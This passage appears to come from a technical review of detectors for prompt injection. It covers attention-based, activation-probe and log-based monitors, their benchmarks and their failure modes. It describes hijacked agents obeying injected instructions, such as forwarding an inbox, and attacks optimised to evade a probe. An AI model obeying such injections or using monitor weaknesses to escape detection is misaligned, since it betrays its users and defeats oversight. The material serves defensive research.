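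Suppose an attack lowers a head's average attention to the instruction from 0.60 to 0.30. If the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.03, the left side is 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10, and the rule keeps the head. If both are 0.05, the left side is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, and the rule rejects it. The rule selects heads whose attention shifts both strongly and consistently. In Llama 3 8B, it keeps about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%).

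The detector then averages attention to the instruction over the selected heads $H$:

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{j \in H} \sum_{s \in I} A^{(j)}_{ts}$$

Here $I$ is the set of instruction tokens, $t$ is the last token and $A^{(j)}_{ts}$ is head $j$'s attention from $t$ to token $s$. The focus score (FS) measures how much attention stays on the instruction, so it falls as attention shifts away. An input counts as an attack if its FS is below a chosen threshold.

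Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUC was 0.99–1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which combines five tasks with four types of attack, and 0.97–0.99 on a smaller dataset from the company deepset. The AUC depends on the choice of heads. On the deepset data, it was 0.986 for Llama 3 with $k = 4$, 0.869 with $k = 5$ and 0.821 with all heads.

The paper describes the method as "training-free", but Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that selecting heads requires labelled examples. They also found that the public code uses a different score, the instruction's share of the attention to the instruction and data combined. (In their own tests on simulated agents, the method was close to guessing for most models.)

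Attention Tracker selects heads by where they attend, whereas function vectors are built from heads selected by their effect on the answer. A head that shifts its attention to injected text may or may not help build the vector for the attacker's task.

### Probes that detect instructions

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs only the external text through a model, without the user's task, and applies a logistic-regression probe to the last token's state at one layer. The reasoning is that a web page or document should contain data, so any instruction in it is suspicious.

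To build PIShield, researchers trained probes on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with inserted instructions. They used text from Wikipedia and the instruction dataset Alpaca, with some passages up to 10,000 words long. They kept the layer whose probe did best on validation data. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the detection model, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average across six datasets and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight.

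If injections are rare, most of PIShield's alarms will be false. It can also flag legitimate instructions, such as the steps in a recipe or manual, because it has no information about what the user asked for.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, added gradients to the activations. Their detector, InstructDetector, also processes the external text without the user's task. It pairs the text $d$ with the reply "Sure", a common response to an instruction, and computes

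$$g = \nabla_{W} \big[-\log P(\text{“Sure”} \mid d)\big]$$

where $W$ stands for the attention weights in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The gradient $g$ describes how those weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply. InstructDetector reduces the gradient to 400,000 numbers, combines it with the last token's state at layer 14, and passes both to a small neural network that classifies the text. The weights themselves do not change.

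InstructDetector's training set had 200 texts, half of them with inserted instructions. Its accuracy was 99.6% on new texts of the same kind and 96.9% on news articles with instructions from BIPIA, a prompt-injection benchmark. When InstructDetector filtered the BIPIA attacks, the share that succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 33.6% to 0.12%.

The gradients contribute little to these results, adding between 0.25 and 1.4 percentage points of accuracy across the four test sets. Without the gradients, accuracy was 99.3% on familiar texts and 96.2% on the news articles.

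Both detectors depend on instruction tuning. InstructDetector's accuracy on familiar texts fell to 74% with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and PIShield found no layer in that model that worked well. These classifiers use the difference between instructions and other text, which post-training seems to strengthen.

### BASIS: attacks the model would resist

A model may ignore an injected instruction and finish its assigned task correctly, in which case blocking the prompt stops useful work without preventing an attack. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate probes for whether an injection is present and whether the model will obey it.

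Both probes use the last token's attention. For each head $j$ they compute

$$\rho_j = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ is the attention to the operator's instructions, $S_{\text{data}}$ is the attention to the data, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is almost the same ratio as in Attention Tracker's public code, but BASIS learns a weight for each head instead of averaging a selected few.

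The existence probe learns from clean and attacked prompts. The breach probe learns only from attacked prompts, with labels that record whether the model followed the injection. To get these labels, the researchers ran the model once on every attack in the training data and checked its answers with rules for each task. During use, BASIS blocks a prompt only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds:

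$$p_{\text{exist}} > \tau_p \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{breach}} > \tau_b$$

The experiments covered six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, four tasks (sentiment, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension) and six instruction templates, numbered 0 to 5. The later templates repeat the task and add explicit safety rules. The next table gives results for sentiment classification in Qwen3-8B, with 500 attacks per template.

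| Template | Attacks the model resists | Resisted attacks that BASIS blocks | Attacks that succeed despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 235 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 457 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 450 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column gives shares of all 500 attacks. With template 0, the model would resist 322 attacks and obey 178. BASIS unnecessarily blocks about 40 of the 322 and lets through 8 of the 178. The existence probe alone would block all 500.

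Sentiment classification is the easiest of the four tasks for the breach probe. Averaged over all models and tasks, the probe separated obeyed from resisted attacks with an AUC of 0.953, and BASIS blocked 18% of the attacks the model would have resisted. For translation, the AUC was 0.919 and BASIS blocked 31% of such attacks.

Qin and colleagues argue that noticing an injection and obeying it are distinct internal events. They point out that the weights of their two probes, an existence probe for noticing and a breach probe for obeying, are nearly orthogonal in the space of attention ratios. But in Qwen3-8B the existence probe uses only about ten of 1,152 heads, so two unrelated probes could easily look orthogonal too. The scores are better evidence, since the existence probe's output predicts obedience with an AUC of only 0.707, far below the breach probe's 0.953. The two-probe design matters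 less, because a single probe trained on clean and attacked prompts to predict obedience reached 0.949.

The breach probe is also easier to evade than the headline figures suggest. When the researchers optimised attacks to evade it, 24% succeeded despite BASIS, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks on the same template.

### RouteGuard: injections inside instructions

Some untrusted text is supposed to contain instructions, so detecting an instruction in it is not enough to identify an attack. For example, AI agents can load "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular job, and an attacker can hide a malicious step in one. *RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that screens these files before the agent uses them.

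RouteGuard splits the file into sections and runs the model several times, each with a different short prompt about answering, using the skill or planning its safe use. One classifier reads how the response tokens distribute their attention over the file. For each layer, it combines three standardised measurements:

$$\text{AHS} = z(U) + z(M) - z(E)$$

Here $U$ is the attention to the most attended section, $M$ is that section's lead over the second most attended, and $E$ is the entropy of the attention, which is high when attention is spread evenly. The attention score (AHS) is therefore high when one section dominates. A second classifier checks hidden states for drift towards a malicious goal, and RouteGuard weights the two signals by their estimated reliability.

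On a set of poisoned skills from the Skill-Inject benchmark, RouteGuard had an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. RouteGuard caught 90.5% of the attacks that a word-based filter had missed in skill descriptions. These results are lower than those for ordinary documents, but detecting attacks in skills is harder because harmless skills also direct the model's behaviour.

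### What activation monitoring costs

The five detectors for ordinary text differ considerably in what they require.

| Detector | Reads | Extra computation per check | Labelled training examples | Uses the trusted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Activations | Two forward passes | 836,220 | Yes |
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights | None | 60 | Yes |
| PIShield | Activations | One forward pass | 20,000 | No |
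| InstructDetector | Activations and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | 200 | No |
| BASIS | Attention weights | None | 100–3,000 per probe | Yes |

"None" means that the detector reuses the model's normal forward pass over the prompt, although the software must make the attention weights available. RouteGuard needs one forward pass for each of its short prompts.

TaskTracker could need less training data and computation than the table suggests. Training on about 5% of its data gave an AUC of 0.9986. In Mistral 7B, probes also worked without the priming prompt, reaching 0.999 at layer 15. Without that prompt, the two recordings can come from the model's normal processing, without extra passes.

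Zou and colleagues measured 0.033 seconds per check for PIShield, 0.038 for Attention Tracker and 0.519 for TaskTracker. Small classifiers that read only the text took about 0.012 seconds. Forward passes take up nearly all the time in activation monitoring, since the probes do very little computation.

All these detectors need access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models usually lack. PIShield and InstructDetector can instead run on a separate open model and screen text before it reaches the closed one. This works for detecting instructions but is less suitable for predicting whether the closed model will obey them, because two models may react differently to the same attack. BASIS therefore has to read the internals of the model it protects.

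These detectors also need the untrusted text to be marked. This is easy for a search tool that inserts web pages into a fixed template, but harder when a user pastes an email into a message along with a request, or when an agent repeats something from a web page in its own notes. If the boundary is wrong, TaskTracker's first recording may already include the attacker's instruction, and subtracting that recording from the later one could remove the evidence of the attack.

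### Comparing the running task with the authorised one

No published detector appears to extract a vector for the task a model is about to perform and compare it with a vector for the authorised task. TaskTracker comes closest, because it first records the model's state after the user's request alone. But it is trained to distinguish clean text from poisoned text, and it gives similar scores whether or not the model switches tasks. BASIS uses attention patterns to predict whether the model will follow an injected instruction, but it doesn't identify either task.

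Other internal detectors are also trained to detect something other than the current task. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes probes for whether an agent has just encountered an injection, and others for whether the model represents a piece of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *PVDetector* (2026) does use the agent's authorised purpose, by comparing hidden states with directions derived from pairs of prompts that comply with or violate the agent's policy. This can show that a request violates the policy, but not which task the model is carrying out.

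Some detectors compare tasks directly with the authorised one, but they use text or behaviour rather than activations. *PromptSleuth* (2025) has a language model summarise the tasks in the trusted and untrusted text in two to five words each, and raises an alarm if any of them are unrelated. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes two methods that check an agent's actions. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goals. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from the injected text.

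A monitor that compares task vectors would have to allow for harmless differences. The results of Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a low similarity might reflect only a change in prompt format. Agents also switch tasks legitimately, for example when a single assignment involves searching for a flight, comparing prices and writing an email, so the monitor would have to take into account which sequences of tasks the user's request allows.

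## What the detectors respond to when tested

Suppose a model is summarising emails, and one email contains a sentence telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. A detector that raises an alarm might be responding to any of five events:

1. The input contains text that reads like an instruction.
2. The model recognises this text as out of place or as an attack.
3. Attention moves from the user's request to the text.
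4. The model's task state changes from summarising to forwarding.
5. The model forwards the inbox.

Only the last two are task substitution. The other three can all happen when the model ignores the sentence and finishes the summary. In a successful attack, most of the five occur together, so a high AUC for separating clean from attacked prompts doesn't show which of them a detector responds to.

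### Scores on attacks that worked and attacks that failed

Gupta and Tembey tried to separate these events by checking whether each attack worked. They gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B 2,000 attacks each, in prompts that clearly marked the user's task and the external text. Another language model judged that Qwen had obeyed 800 of the attacks and Gemma 569. Gupta and Tembey then measured how well five internal signals separated each group from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

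Two of the signals were PIShield's probe and Attention Tracker's focus score, both adapted to these prompts. The third was a probe trained to tell whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection, from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, a role probe, measures how much the external text resembles a system message in the model's activations. The last, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words that the model might later produce, which can include words about attacks.

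| Signal (AUC) | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. A blatant injection is probably easy to detect and also easy for the model to refuse, so these detectors may do worst on the attacks that matter most. Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks, which makes sense because a model has to attend to an instruction to follow it.

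The obeyed attacks may also differ from the others in wording, length or source. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, all made with one recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 obeyed attacks for Gemma, so a signal that reacted to the recipe's wording would look like a signal of obedience. They make up only 53 of 800 for Qwen, which shows the same pattern, so the rewriting can't fully explain it. Comparing pairs of attacks with nearly identical wording but different outcomes would be a better test.

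A probe's score can reflect more than its training labels record. The exposure probe's labels record only whether an injection was present, yet it scored attacks higher when the model obeyed them. A model can also recognise an attack without resisting it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

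None of the five signals measures the task state itself. Attention to the injected text comes closest in this experiment, but a model could also attend to the text in order to refuse it.

### Attention Tracker on agents

Attention Tracker reports that its attention heads can be chosen once, on synthetic sentences, and used on other data without retraining. Kawasaki and Lee tested this claim on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their datasets covered single prompts (deepset) and attacks on an email assistant (LLMail-Inject), models that use tools (InjecAgent) and agents that work through several steps (AgentDojo).

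They also tried a variant called AttnDA, which keeps every head and learns a weight for each. For head $j$, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2) + \varepsilon}$$

where the means and standard deviations describe the head's focus on the user's request, as in Attention Tracker's own rule, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the weights stable. Suppose an attack lowers one head's focus from 0.60 to 0.30 and raises another's from 0.30 to 0.40, with all standard deviations at 0.05. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the weights are −0.30/0.005 = −60 and 0.10/0.005 = 20. Attention Tracker would discard both heads, the first as too variable and the second because its focus moves in the wrong direction.

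The table gives the average AUC over the five models, with each method fitted either to the synthetic sentences or to training data from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
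| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The claim roughly holds for short prompts but fails on AgentDojo, where tool outputs are long and structured. In the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, attacks on AgentDojo raised focus on the user's request in 42% of heads. Attention Tracker's rule discards all of these heads, which would explain why even training on AgentDojo barely helped it. The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases.

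These results seem to conflict with the 0.949 that Attention Tracker reached on Qwen3.6. Gupta and Tembey used one explicit prompt layout, which may suit the method. Kawasaki and Lee also didn't separate attacks by outcome, and if the models ignored most of the AgentDojo injections, there may have been little shift in attention to detect.

### Failures on unfamiliar data

Probes on activations have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes for harmful requests rather than injections. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were about 99% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections.

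To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly passed only 8–37% of these as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless requests, the probes passed 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with most of its accuracy scores above 95%.

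These probes were trained on only two datasets, so their failure on a third is not very surprising. Fomin (2026) ran a fairer test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. For each dataset, Fomin trained on the other 17 and tested on the one left out.

| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
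| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes differed much more on some datasets than they did on average. With InjecAgent left out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the smaller Qwen probe caught none.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can often label a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset. A classifier trained to name the dataset from sparse autoencoder features was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Removing the features Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or deleting the directions that identify datasets, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

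A probe that generalises imperfectly may still be the best detector available. At the same false-alarm rate, Fomin's Llama probe caught more indirect and agentic attacks than two widely used text classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, even when it had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

### What probes learn from agent runs

Holding out whole datasets from training can't reveal a shortcut that every dataset shares. Dong and colleagues' exposure probe illustrates the risk. They trained it on AgentDojo runs from eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on new attacks, system prompts and applications. But the harmless cases were other steps of attacked runs, before the injection arrived or after the agent had moved on, so they differed from the attacked steps in timing and length as well as in whether the injection was present.

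Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already found a problem of this kind in a web agent built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Their probe detected malicious banners on screenshots with an AUC of 0.998, but it could not reliably distinguish them from otherwise identical banners containing gibberish, although this was tested on only 20 pairs. For injections in page text, four numbers about the step and prompt length gave an AUC of 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705. This comparison favors the four numbers because one of them was the change in length from the clean version of the same prompt, which a real monitor would not have.

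Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested prompt-injection probes on six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. They first built a classifier that had no access to the model. It used seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. In the usual test, it reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had seen during training and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00.

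They then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless cases at the same point in the same task. A "clean twin" came from a run without the injection. A "look-alike" kept the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third kind contained an instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Against clean twins, the AUC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes still scored attacks above their twins most of the time, with a median AUC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injection. But at the default threshold they also flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

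### Training with matched clean examples

Kale and Vishwanath then added such cases to the training data. They used clean runs and look-alikes as harmless examples, and the attackers' requests in plain text as further attacks, so that the classifier could not infer the label from position or formatting. They also switched to a more strongly regularised classifier. The table gives medians over the six models. The "Successful attacks" row covers attacks that the agent obeyed, and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The other percentages use the default threshold.

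| | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, matched | New applications, standard | New applications, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
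| Successful attacks caught | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

In familiar applications, matched training removes most of the false alarms with almost no drawback. This improvement comes from the new data, because the new classifier still flagged 59% of the twins when trained on the old data. Most of the increase in attacks caught comes from the new classifier, which caught 91% without the new data. Clean twins and look-alikes reduced different kinds of false alarm, and only training with both reduced both kinds.

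The benefit is less clear in new applications. The matched probe raised few false alarms but missed many plain-text attacks. With the threshold instead set to flag 1% of the new application's own normal outputs, the matched probe caught 74% of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 87%. A threshold that strict leaves most clean twins unflagged, so the standard probe's shortcut does less harm.

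The remedy for formatting also transferred only partly to new templates. The look-alikes in training all copied one attack template. When harmless notices used two other templates, the matched probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. AgentDojo also reuses the same attacker accounts, so the probe may have learned some of those strings.

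Matched training doesn't require activations. A simple text classifier trained on the same data flagged only 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications, down from 81%. In new applications, it caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the new application's traffic. With the threshold from training, it caught only 38%, while the probe caught 82%. The probe's main advantage over the classifier was that its threshold carried over better to new applications.

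Larger models and more labels help too. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets of matched pairs with up to a million labels each, and measured the probe's error as one minus its AUC. With enough labels, the error follows

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. For judging whether statements are true, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The prompt-injection task followed a law of the same form.

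However, they built their injection pairs by putting a harmful and a harmless request inside the same injected document, and they labelled only the harmful one as positive. A harmless request can still divert a model from its assigned task, for example by making it write a poem instead of a summary. A probe that followed these labels perfectly would ignore that injection. Kale and Vishwanath label such an injection as positive, but their labels don't record whether the model obeyed it. Matching removes accidental differences between the two classes, and the remaining difference depends on how the researchers defined those classes.

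### Asking the model to classify its input

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve generalisation by changing the prompt. They appended a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction's effects before the model writes its real answer.

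They tested three models on 13 benchmarks, again leaving out one dataset at a time. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, whose probe had little room to improve. Asking for the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well in Llama and Gemma. Appending an unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference in Llama but raised Gemma's score by 1.3 points, so some of Gemma's gain comes from appending any text at all.

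A gain of four points is useful, but it is small beside the gaps of 8 to 16.5 points that Fomin measured. The method also has a drawback for monitoring the task, because the appended instruction gives the model a new task, classification, just before the probe reads its state. This may make information about the input easier to detect, but it probably makes the task that the model would otherwise have carried out harder to detect.

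### Why most alarms can be false

Injections are rare in most settings. Suppose a company screens 100,000 documents, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of the injected documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. That gives 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

A detector this accurate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.97. For 90% of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 95 injections, it could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 9,500.

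If the model follows one in five of the injections that the detector catches, only 19 of the 1,094 alarms, or fewer than 2%, are for cases where the model switched tasks. One in five is plausible, since Kale and Vishwanath's agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs with the main attack template.

False alarms matter less if they trigger a second check instead of blocking the document. Suppose a slower detector examines the 1,094 flagged documents and keeps 90% of the real injections and 1% of the rest. About 86 real injections and 10 false alarms remain. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to formatting that looks like an attack.

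Second checks also take time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many would be needed for a million tool outputs in familiar applications, with 1% of the outputs attacked. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, and the matched probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, this would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the matched probe.

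### Reading the log instead of the activations

A detector can also look for the fifth event directly, by examining what an agent did. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a transformer with fewer than two million parameters to read an agent's log, which records the tool, its arguments, the result and the agent's stated reasoning at each step. DriftNet also checks whether the agent sent anything to an address or website outside the user's known contacts. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it could also monitor closed models.

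DriftNet labels each step as benign, hijacked, the point where an injection entered, or an injection that the agent resisted. The training and test runs shared no task templates. Among 1,722 test runs, it flagged 763 of the 775 in which an attack succeeded and none of the 218 in which the agent resisted one. It also flagged 6 of 204 runs with legitimate content that resembled an attack, and 8 of 525 ordinary runs. Its overall F1 score was 0.983, and it identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks.

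The result for resisted attacks is the most relevant here, because most of the internal detectors can't distinguish the presence of an injection from its success. This is easier for DriftNet because its input includes what happened after the agent read the injection. That also means its warning may come too late to prevent the damage. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on unfinished logs, but they didn't test this.

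The data may also make the task too easy. Llama 3.3 70B generated every run, and each run has only 3 to 11 steps. Each run is set in an invented world of people and companies, and the world alone is enough to predict correctly whether the run contains a successful attack 87% of the time. DriftNet could identify the world from names in the text. Knowing the world doesn't show which step was hijacked, though, so the step labels are better evidence than the overall score.

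Even if the test results are accurate, most of DriftNet's alarms would be false if hijackings were rare. If it flagged 1.5% of ordinary runs, as it did in the test, and one run in 1,000 were hijacked, only about 6% of its alarms would be real. Both internal and log-based detectors are also vulnerable to inputs designed to evade a particular monitor.

### When the user changes the task

A user may ask for a summary and then ask for a translation instead, or tell an agent to follow the setup steps in a downloaded file. In the second case, external text legitimately sets the task, so the model should attend to that text, change its task state and act on the instructions. All three events would look much the same in an attack.

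The AgentDojo runs each begin with one user request, so they don't show how a probe reacts when the user changes the request partway through. It may react badly. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that Gupta and Tembey cite, defences that had seemed effective in fixed tests also blocked helpful instructions from outside sources. DriftNet's list of known contacts could cause a similar problem if a user asked an agent, halfway through a job, to send the results to a new client.
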